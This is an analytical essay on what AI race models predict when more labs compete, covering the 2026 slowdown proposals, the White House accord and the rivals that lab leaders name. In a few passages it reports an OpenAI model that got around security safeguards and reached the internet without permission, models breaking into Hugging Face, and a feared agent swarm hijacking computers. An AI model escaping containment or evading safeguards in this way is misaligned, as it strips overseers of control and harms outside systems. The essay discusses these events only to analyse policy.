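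## What race models say about one more competitor, 2016 to 2026

Nobody can rerun the years since 2023 without xAI or Meta's new lab, but a race model offers a substitute. Its designer describes a simplified race, changes the number of competitors and calculates how careful each would be. The models differ on how a third or fourth competitor affects the others. Much of the difference depends on what they assume about how much more a lab values winning than merely surviving, and whether each new lab adds a danger of its own.

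### How a small lead erodes safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models several teams racing to build the first true AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works. If the AI fails, the result is a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) notes that the model assumes this disaster affects every competitor equally.

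A working AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its enmity, e, which ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, but it can't be as careful as it would like. Its safety level is

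s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team. If the lead is larger than e, the winner takes full precautions.

Suppose the lead is 0.3 and the enmity 0.5. The leader then chooses a safety level of 0.6, which leaves a 40% chance of disaster. To overtake it, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.3, which would give it about a 30% chance of an AI worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, which has the same expected value, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any more careful, the second team would cut its safety and win.

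Now a new team arrives only 0.1 behind the leader. The leader can stay ahead only by lowering its safety to 0.2, which doubles the chance of disaster to 80%.

In this version, an entrant's rank matters more than the number of teams. A new team in third place changes nothing, because the leader only has to stay ahead of the team in second. A new team that takes first place by a wide margin makes the race safer.

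### What happens on average as teams join

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Capability mostly decides who wins if μ is large, but if μ is small, a team gains more by dropping precautions than by being more capable.

When enmity between teams (e) and the importance of capability relative to safety (μ) are both 1, and every team knows the others' capabilities, the chance of disaster in the model is 67% with two teams, 75% with three and 80% with four. With more teams, the top two tend to be closer in capability, so the leader can take fewer safety precautions without being overtaken.

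Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, are more careful. With the same values, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four. The risk rises because a small cut in safety improves a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has, but hurts the team only if it wins, which happens less often in a larger field. If skill matters enough, these teams take full precautions, and adding one more makes no difference. With μ at 4, for example, the risk is zero for two, three or four teams and 20% for five.

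An extra team can also reduce the risk if each team knows its own capability but not the others'. In that case, only weak teams take chances, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. At an enmity of 0.5, a third team lowers the risk from 2.1% to 0.9% when μ is 6, but raises it from 56% to 63% when μ is 1.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI research was close to the version of their model in which no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. The labs of 2026 are closer to the version in which capabilities are public, since benchmarks quickly rank their released models, although the labs know less about one another's unreleased ones. With two teams and e and μ at 1, moving from the first version to the second would raise the risk from 50% to 67%. Adding a third team to the first version would raise it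 by the same amount.

### Why splitting resources favours speed

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) give each firm a budget instead of fixed capabilities. The firm divides it between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

If two firms split into four while the total number of researchers and chips stayed the same, each firm would move resources from safety to speed, and AGI would arrive sooner and with a higher risk of catastrophe. A single firm would value speed only because it brings AGI closer, but a firm with rivals also values it because it takes some of their chance of winning. The industry as a whole gains nothing from this second benefit, since it only shifts the chance of winning between firms. In a more divided industry,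 each firm's rivals hold more of the total chance of winning, so the firm has more to gain from speed.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving it. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a firm may as well try to win because a catastrophe would hit it whether or not it had taken part.

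A made-up example shows how this can be rational. Suppose winning is worth 1 to a firm, a catastrophe is worth −5, and AGI has a 30% chance of causing one. Even for the winner, AGI is worth 0.7 minus 1.5, or −0.8, so the firm would prefer that nobody built it. But if its rivals will build it anyway, the firm expects to lose 1.5 by staying out and only about 1.3 by joining with a one-in-four chance of winning. The example assumes that the firm's entry doesn't increase the danger, which favors joining. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar result from a model of investment timing and calls the range of conditions that produce it the "suicide region".

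In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI closer, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical size. They add to the risk in a crowded market but may reduce it in a market with few firms, where a firm that still expects to gain from AGI has good reason to spend some of the money on safety. xAI and Meta hired from an existing pool of researchers but also brought billions of dollars of new money. In the model, they would have sped up the industry, but their effect on its safety would depend on how crowded it already was.

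Another competitor can also reduce the risk if it is careful enough. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a government project that put safety before speed could encourage private firms to be more cautious. A private lab that ignored commercial deadlines, as Safe Superintelligence (SSI) promised to do, might have a similar effect, though SSI also wants to advance as fast as it safely can.

### The price of a month's delay

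In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculates how much faster labs go when another one joins the race. He models what he calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to use for research into stronger models. A lab that uses less reaches the end of the period later, which gives safety research more time.

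Gan measures danger as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens if it has not happened already. Hazards add up over time, so 1% a month for a year totals 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of catastrophe.

A lab accepts one more month of delay only if a month's delay by every lab would cut the total hazard by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)Π / (Π + NB)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's example |
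|---|---|---|
| N | Number of labs | 2, 3 or 4 |
| r | Value a lab loses each month because it prefers to be paid sooner | 0.25% a month |
| κ | How strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning | 0.075 per month |
| Π | The prize for commercial leadership | Three times B |
| B | What a lab is worth if it survives but doesn't win the prize | 1 |

The first term, Nr, contains the hazard externality. A catastrophe would destroy every lab's value, but a lab that speeds up considers only its own loss. With three equal labs, that is one third of the total, so a lab will give up a month only if doing so cuts the hazard by three times as much as it would require if it counted everyone's loss.

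The second term comes from the contest. At Gan's value of κ, a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. Each new lab therefore adds a rival against which a head start improves the leader's odds. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of the prize, compared with one third if all three are level.

For three labs, the first term is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%. The second is 7.5% × 2 × 3/6, or 7.5%. Their sum is about 8.3% a month.

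| Labs | Ordinary impatience | Hazard externality | Contest | Required cut in hazard | Compute spent on research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.0% a month | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 0.50% | 7.5% | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 0.25% | 0.75% | 9.6% | 10.6% a month | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

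In Gan's model, adding a third lab shortens the takeoff period by almost ten months, and adding a fourth shortens it by a little over three more. A fifth makes no difference, because four labs already use 95% of their compute for research and Gan reserves the other 5% for safety.

The inputs are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on research. The row for three labs therefore reflects these choices and is not a finding. The model contributes only the difference between the rows, which also depends heavily on κ. If a head start were half as valuable, three labs would take 29.4 months, so a wrong guess about κ could matter about as much as the presence of one competitor.

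Gan also tries a full-speed catastrophe risk of 25%. With three labs, the required cut is then only 1.7% a month. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of κ makes three labs behave as he assumes. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk are 5% to 10%, though the surveys did not ask specifically about a full-speed takeoff.

With the original inputs, the contest matters much more than the hazard externality. Three labs would take 55 months if the prize didn't depend on speed, and 69 months if one rule set the same pace for all three. But the two forces reinforce each other, because a lab that ignores most of the danger gives more weight to everything it gains from speed. When Gan averages over the order in which he removes them, the contest accounts for 65% of the extra risk. At the lower danger level it accounts for 44%, less than the externality does.

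### When a fourth lab doesn't hurry the others

In these calculations, a new lab adds no danger of its own. Gan assumes that the total hazard at a given pace is the same for two labs as for four, so each lab's part shrinks when another joins. He also tries the alternative, in which every lab carries a fixed hazard equal to one third of the total for three labs. The required cut then becomes

3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)Π / (Π + NB)

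With his numbers, this gives 7.5% a month for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five. A fourth lab still gives each of the others one more rival to take odds from. But each lab has a smaller chance of winning the prize, so more of what it could lose in a catastrophe is value it would keep whether or not it won. With a prize worth three times that value, the contest term peaks at three labs, and a fourth makes each of the others slightly slower.

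The total risk still rises in Gan's calibration, because a fourth lab is another place where a catastrophe can start. If all four kept the old pace, the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to about 84%. They slow down a little, so the increase would be somewhat smaller.

The fixed hazard seems to suit the danger Gan has in mind, losing control of an AI system. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the failure was in OpenAI's own tests, and another lab with its own models would have had a separate chance of a similar failure. His first assumption better suits dangers that depend on how quickly the technology as a whole advances, such as society having too little time to prepare.

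Polborn, one of the economists behind the 2026 budget model, had earlier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. His *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025) found that a race is most reckless with two competitors and that additional ones make it safer. In his model, players choose how far to loosen the limits on a technology, which causes a catastrophe if the limits are loosened past an unknown point. Only the player with the loosest limits determines whether they reach that point. A more careful player is less likely to win and doesn't prevent a catastrophe, so it loosens its limits too. In equilibrium, all players choose the same limits, and how strict these can be depends only on the player who values winning most.

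A third player reduces recklessness in Polborn's model because a small advantage is less likely to decide a larger contest. His formula and Gan's fixed-hazard formula turn out to contain the same expression for the number of labs:

(N − 1)v / (N(N + v))

Here v is the value of the prize divided by what a lab would keep if it survived without winning. A third lab increases this expression only if v is greater than 1, a fourth only if v is greater than 5, and a fifth only if v is greater than 11. Polborn mostly considers labs that fear a catastrophe more than they want to win, so v is small and the worst number of labs is two. Gan sets v at 3, so the worst number is three.

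The papers therefore disagree more about how much a lab has to lose than about how competition works. Google would keep a very large business if another company won the AI race, so its v is fairly low. Nearly all of SSI's value depends on reaching superintelligence. In both models, a lab like SSI would race harder if it were strong enough to have a real chance of winning.

The number of competitors stops mattering if the strongest is almost certain to win. Polborn finds that all the players then drop their limits entirely, even if they value victory very little compared with avoiding a catastrophe.

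### A leader that can stop and a follower that won't

In these models, each lab chooses its pace or precautions once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms risk a catastrophe that would permanently end their profits.

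In the cautious equilibrium, the follower always races until it catches up. The leader may race for a while, then pause until either safety research or the follower catches up. This equilibrium doesn't hold if the risk is too low, because each firm does better by racing forever. If the risk is high enough, it isn't an equilibrium for both firms to always race, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while.

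For risks in between, the firms can end up either racing or slowing down together. Both would prefer to slow down together, but neither wants to slow down against a rival that never will. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down against such a rival ends up with only 1.5% less than if it had kept racing, but that loss is enough to keep the race going. This can happen over a wider range of risks if one firm's progress takes more profit from the other.

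Fudenberg and Koh don't consider a third firm. Gan's model, which allows for several firms, suggests that an extra competitor makes it harder for one lab's restraint to spread to the others. When one of two equal labs slows down slightly, the other slows down too. With three labs, the others slow down only if the prize is more than three times B, and with four, only if it is more than eight times B. Otherwise they speed up, if they can. UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the budget model, in which competitors should slow down if one firm convincingly commits to caution.

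In Gan's example, a larger cut by one lab reduces the chance of catastrophe, but not by much. If one of three labs almost stops its research, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to 6%.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward one step, while Unsafe moved a player one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff.

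The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further one, so players didn't know when it would end. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of an experimental currency, while each round paid at most 2.4. But the winner could lose everything, and the risk rose with the proportion of their choices that were Unsafe. For a player who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

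The analysis covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that a person's general attitude to risk would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Participants chose Unsafe often in every group.

The results about rivals come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers did after their planned ones had failed. A player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the opponent had just done so. For a player who had just played Safe and was level in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it. This result held in every version of the analysis.

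The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, and falling behind increased those odds. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). It disappeared among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe.

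Every participant had exactly one rival, so the experiment can't show what adding a competitor does. It also doesn't model the risk that unsafe play poses to others, because a player who chose Unsafe risked only their own winnings. Its best result is that carelessness can spread between rivals, but the labs' record has not shown this.

### How well the models fit xAI, Meta and the startups

Gan assumes identical labs, but real entrants start behind. If a fourth lab will arrive a year after three evenly matched competitors, his contest formula gives it a 12% chance of the prize, instead of the 25% it would have as an equal. With a fixed hazard per lab, the contest part of the other labs' required cut is then 7.4% a month, compared with 7.5% before the fourth lab joined. A lab that far behind adds its own danger but barely changes the leaders' pace. In the model with known capabilities, a third-placed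 team doesn't change the leader's safety at all.

This agrees fairly well with the record. OpenAI's reported "code red" came after Google took the lead, not after a release by xAI or Meta. But one episode is weak support for any of these models, since almost any theory would predict that a company would be alarmed at losing first place.

None of the models includes a market for researchers, which is where Meta had its best-documented effect. In the Gan model, every new lab has its own chips and the existing labs' resources don't change. The budget model's fixed pool represents hiring more realistically, since a researcher who moves from OpenAI to Meta doesn't change the total. That model predicts that such moves shift work from safety to speed. One could test this prediction by comparing the number of safety staff at both companies before and after the summer of 2025, but not by comparing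 pay.

Armstrong and colleagues' model could also include hiring. When the second team hires someone from the leader, the lead shrinks by twice that person's value, because the leader loses it and the second team gains it. Suppose the lead is 0.3, the enmity is 0.5, and the hire is worth 0.05 to either team. The lead then falls to 0.2, and the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.4. Meta was not in second place, so its hiring would have had this effect only if it also brought Google or Anthropic closer to OpenAI.

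Most of the models also have a single finish line, but in the real race the lead has changed hands often. If customers switch as easily as that suggests, a month's head start may be worth less than Gan assumes. But the first lab to automate its own research might gain a permanent lead, in which case he has set κ too low.

Polborn's prediction that all labs end up equally careful fits the evidence worst. When xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, other leading labs were still publishing theirs. Those labs may not have believed that the least careful lab already determined the risk for everyone. They may also have wanted to reassure regulators and business customers, who don't appear in the model.

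### When a foreign lab would count for less or more

Gan models only American labs. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they don't work out how a foreign firm would differ from a domestic one. The following is therefore an inference from the papers' formulas, not one of their results.

A foreign lab would matter less if it competed for less of the prize. If American customers couldn't buy from Chinese labs, an American lab would gain little at home by staying ahead of them, although it would still compete with them elsewhere. A foreign lab would also matter less if it were behind. At Gan's value of κ, a lab that arrives six months later has 64% of the odds of a level rival, but a domestic lab equally far behind would have the same disadvantage.

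Copying makes a larger difference. In Gan's contest, only the gap between arrival dates affects the odds. If a foreign lab only copies the leader's models and always arrives six months later, the leader can't widen the gap or improve its odds by hurrying. But the Chinese labs also do their own research, and the leader could still outrun that part of their progress. Gan's model also leaves out the pressure a copier puts on prices.

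A foreign lab would put more pressure on the leader's safety level if it hated losing more. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, but their reasoning still holds if enmity varies. The leader then has to hold off each follower separately, and the follower with the lowest ratio of gap to enmity determines the leader's safety level. If a domestic rival is 0.1 behind with an enmity of 0.25, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.4. A foreign rival that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 would force it down to 0.3, despite being three times as far back. The ratio uses the follower's enmity, so a Chinese lab's attitude to an American victory would affect the result directly. American fears of a Chinese victory would instead act by raising what the leader itself gains from winning.

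Secrecy could also make a foreign lab affect the race more than an American one. Fudenberg and Koh find that two firms are less able to slow down together if each can hide its progress for longer, because a firm that breaks the arrangement gains a bigger lead before the other notices. American labs hire one another's staff and probably learn much about unreleased work that way. They have fewer such contacts with labs in Beijing or Hangzhou. When a Chinese lab publishes its weights, outsiders can examine its models more easily than those of a closed American lab, but the weights don't show what it has developed since.

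## The slowdown proposals of 2026 and the rivals that labs name

In race models, fear of a rival keeps a lab from slowing down. In 2026 the heads of several leading labs said that AI was advancing too fast, so they had to explain why they had not already slowed. Their explanations are the most direct evidence of whom they think they are racing. Although they wrote these explanations for customers, investors and politicians, some also delayed their own models, which makes what they wrote easier to believe.

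### From the employees' letter to Amodei's essay

Employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, at the end of July 2026. In ChinaTalk's podcast discussion *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalls that in mid-August people were angrier about data centres than about dangerous AI. By September that anger had merged with alarm about the attack on Hugging Face.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that labs must slow the rate at which they improve their models. AI had begun to help build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and he thought progress had been drastically faster since about the summer. He also feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He had seen little point in a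 slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each lab would let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access, and Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

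Anthropic could admit evaluators without anyone's consent, but it needed its American competitors' cooperation to limit the pace of development and Beijing's to reach a global agreement. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic had promised only to let others watch it, and that any actual slowdown always depended on someone else.

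### How the other labs replied

Altman agreed that labs needed to pace the frontier. He said OpenAI had been discussing this for weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman also promised to admit evaluators and said a few days later that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan, and that xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster.

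Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Zuckerberg rejected a general slowdown, citing Meta's own delay of a Muse model.

These endorsements are weak evidence that the labs were willing to slow down. A lab that is behind gains if everyone slows, because the leaders lose more of their advantage. Musk's best model was about five months behind the leaders that summer, and Google's flagship model was late. Altman had more to lose, because OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra.

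### OpenAI's pause and the White House accord

OpenAI did slow down in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. The company paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models, and later said that the pause had hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. OpenAI did not wait for a rival to pause first. But it was reacting to an accident, and a company might accept a loss to fix a broken safeguard even if it would not accept one to slow progress in general.

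On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company agreed to set up four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and does not address how fast labs develop their models.

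Zuckerberg could therefore sign it just weeks after rejecting a slowdown. Trump's signature didn't signal a change of mind either. The New Indian Express reports that he had called fear of AI a "hoax" within three days of Amodei's essay.

### The proposals and delays of November

On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different kind of limit. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that he wanted developers to commit not to cross common thresholds until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The thresholds could depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. He did not say where the first threshold should be.

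The leading lab would reach a limit of this kind first and stop, while other labs could continue until they reached it too. The idea came from OpenAI, and Altman endorsed it, even though the company would lose its lead in the models that labs are allowed to build.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and rules on the pace of the frontier generally. For the speed limit, Amodei wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Anthropic has started with a 14-day wait that exempts safety work, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

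Anthropic also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the company moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller research projects continued, so Anthropic will recover part of the lost time. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if the work was not far enough along by January.

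This partly answers Infobae's objection, but it seems inconsistent with Anthropic's earlier argument. In February the company dropped its promise to pause alone. Downes (2026), in a commentary on Amodei's September essay, relays a statement, evidently Anthropic's, that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the public deliberation that was missing. Six weeks may be a short enough delay for Anthropic to accept. The company had also raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, so it no longer had to worry about how a delay would affect the sale.

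### Which rivals they name

The table shows whom these people described as competitors when they argued for or against slowing down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes the statements by Zuckerberg and Trump. Business Standard summarises the essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on the same day as Amodei's.

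| Speaker | Position | Rivals named |
|---|---|---|
| Zuckerberg, August | Speed up American innovation | "Geopolitical rivals" |
| Amodei, September | Slow down together | Commercial competitors and authoritarian states |
| Trump, September | Don't slow down | "China, and all others" |
| Altman and Brockman, November | Set common standards | Competitors that move faster, of no stated nationality |
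| Amodei, November | Pass a law, and delay one training run | Other US labs and Chinese labs |

The speakers who opposed a slowdown named foreign rivals most readily. Those who wanted one also worried about American competitors, which makes sense because anyone who wants labs to slow down together has to say what would happen to the first lab to do so.

Amodei gave the most useful answer because he included numbers. Freedom Bunker reports that he called the six-week delay "very substantial", since the leading American labs are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead the Chinese ones by more than six to 12. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about an eighth to a quarter of a lead of six to 12 months over the Chinese labs. If Anthropic slowed down alone, it would therefore risk its own position in the American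 market much more than the American position against China.

### The case that China is the main obstacle

People who see China as the main rival can reply that American competition is a problem the United States could solve by itself. Congress can bind OpenAI, xAI and any startup founded in California next year, but not Moonshot or DeepSeek. Even if American rivals cause most of the haste today, a law could remove that cause and leave the Chinese labs free to overtake everyone who obeyed it.

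Amodei accepted much of this argument in early 2025. When ChinaTalk asked him about the objection that American legislation would let China jump ahead, he called it "absolutely correct". He proposed that America build a lead through export controls and then use part of it to make its own systems safer. With a two-year lead, for example, it might devote six months to that work. In a policy paper about 2028, Anthropic likewise argued that democracies must lead in AI and that their advantage in computing power gave them the means to do so.

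Other advocates think the stakes are so high that almost any risk of losing is too much. Rendall and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's *The free world must prevail* (June 2024) among writings arguing that whoever reaches superintelligence first could take over the world. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. In September 2026, Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter".

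Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that America cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei does more to assert the danger of a Chinese lead than to demonstrate it. A country could lead in some capabilities and not others, and a slightly better model doesn't obviously produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence, and that by racing, America could provoke the competition it is trying to win.

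A slowdown might also shrink the American lead less than it seems. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from them. Chinese labs can train on the answers of American models, copy techniques that already work and read about promising ideas. If American labs held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, so the gap might hardly change.

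ChinaTalk expects limits on American labs' compute to reduce the US lead more, because Chinese labs could keep using their own compute. But halving a lab's research compute slows it by less than half. In Gan's model of the period when AI takes over AI research, cutting research from 50% to 25% of compute lengthens the period from 18 months to about 22. That four-month delay is shorter than the present US lead over China, but would use up most of it. The figure depends on Gan's assumptions that available compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace.

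The New Indian Express criticises Amodei's plan for China on other grounds, using a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Under some conditions in the model, both players would stop if each could trust the other, but under others the leader pauses while the follower sprints to catch up. The article says Amodei's plan fits the second case, since he wants to slow American labs while export controls hold back Chinese ones. But the follower in the model stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and taking away its chips doesn't have that effect. This would make sharing information about accidents more valuable than Amodei's emphasis on chips suggests. He has since welcomed a hotline between the American and Chinese governments for reporting incidents.

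One point in the same article supports the case for China as the main obstacle. Amodei compared a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but no one outside a data centre can tell whether an AI system inside it is training its successor or answering users' questions. The American government could put inspectors in American labs to check, but it would need Beijing's permission to do so in China.

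### The case that American rivals are the main obstacle

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, blames a race in which a few tech companies compete for market share and investors' money. He quotes a warning about commercial incentives by Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and adds that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote it.

A lab that slows down alone can lose customers, researchers and investors to a single American competitor, but it would lose few researchers or investors to a Chinese one. ChinaTalk argues that even if the whole American industry slowed down, the revenue it gave up would not necessarily go to Chinese labs. An American business waiting for a better Claude might keep using the old one, whereas it could switch to a better GPT at once if only Anthropic had slowed down.

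Past events also support this explanation. OpenAI raised pay in 2015 for fear of DeepMind, Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019 for fear of Google, and Altman reportedly declared his "code red" in 2025 after Google took the lead. No Chinese lab led in any of those years. The labs already had plenty of reason to hurry before Chinese models came close, although an advocate of the China view can fairly answer that past haste is a poor guide to the race now that those models are much closer.

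Competition among American labs can spread caution too. In his November essay, Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He claims that after a few recruits do this, the other companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company, but it fits a market in which labs compete hard for the same people. A lab in Beijing that does not recruit from that pool would rarely get this feedback.

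In the same essay Amodei concedes that Anthropic can influence others most when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the labs closely, is harsher in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic's example encourages others to pursue superintelligence as well as better safety practices, and that those practices are still far from good enough. Both explain how one American lab speeds up another without relying on competition from China.

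There is less evidence that rivals took advantage of Anthropic's delay. Freedom Bunker contrasts the delay with Google's release of four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, but Google released all four before Anthropic announced the delay, so the releases can't have been a response to it.

### Whether China is a convenient excuse

If China were only an excuse for commercial haste, companies would bring it up when they wanted lighter regulation or government contracts, whether or not Chinese labs were close. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a good deal of this. In 2018, almost seven years before DeepSeek's R1, Zuckerberg warned the Senate, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would mean that "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In January 2025 Alexandr Wang,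 then head of Scale AI, which had pushed for the military to use more AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win the AI war.

Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". A company that knows this will mention China even if its managers worry more about Google. Transformer acknowledges that some advocates sincerely believe in the danger, though people can come to believe an argument that serves them.

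This explanation fits Amodei less well, because someone who used China as an excuse for haste would not ask Congress for a speed limit or delay his own training run. But the China policies he supports do help Anthropic. Export controls keep chips from its Chinese competitors, and measures against distillation protect its models from copying. He may therefore be using China to justify rules that suit Anthropic, though not to justify going faster.

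The excuse theory fits only some speakers. It explains Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony well, because he was asking to avoid a rule and faced no Chinese lab near the frontier. It doesn't show that officials in Washington are insincere about China. Even if the foreign threat is real, it could be a poor explanation of why a particular lab shortened its tests.

### Why the accord doesn't slow the race

Gan applied his race model to the White House accord and found that the accord would leave the pace unchanged. Labs would still gain as much from arriving first, and each could still choose how much compute to use for research. With three labs and his original figures, they would still use 50% of their compute for research.

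The accord could still reduce the danger if audits pushed labs to do more safety work. Gan tried raising every lab's safety research from 5% of its compute to 25%. Labs then felt safer going faster, so they raised their capabilities research from 50% to 75%. As a result, the chance of catastrophe fell only from 75% to about 54%. If a binding rule had also set their pace, it would have fallen to about 4%.

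But the 25% and 75% shares would leave those labs no compute for customers, whose payments fund the chips, so no real lab could do this for long. Gan leaves that revenue out of the labs' calculations, so his result probably exaggerates how much labs would speed up in response to better safety work. The finding that the accord itself does nothing about speed doesn't depend on this omission, because the signatories made no promise about it.

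He also expects that a voluntary promise to slow down would fail, since one lab's restraint does little to slow the others. If one of three labs cut its research from 50% of its compute to 10%, the others would cut theirs only to 46%. Even if every other lab keeps an agreement, a lab that secretly speeds up improves its chance of winning, so the labs need some way to check on one another.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to provide that check. Mowshowitz doubts that they can yet, because the labs have not given them everything a real employee would see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that xAI or Meta could write risk reports that meet a law's formal requirements without serving its purpose, though he thinks the other labs could too.

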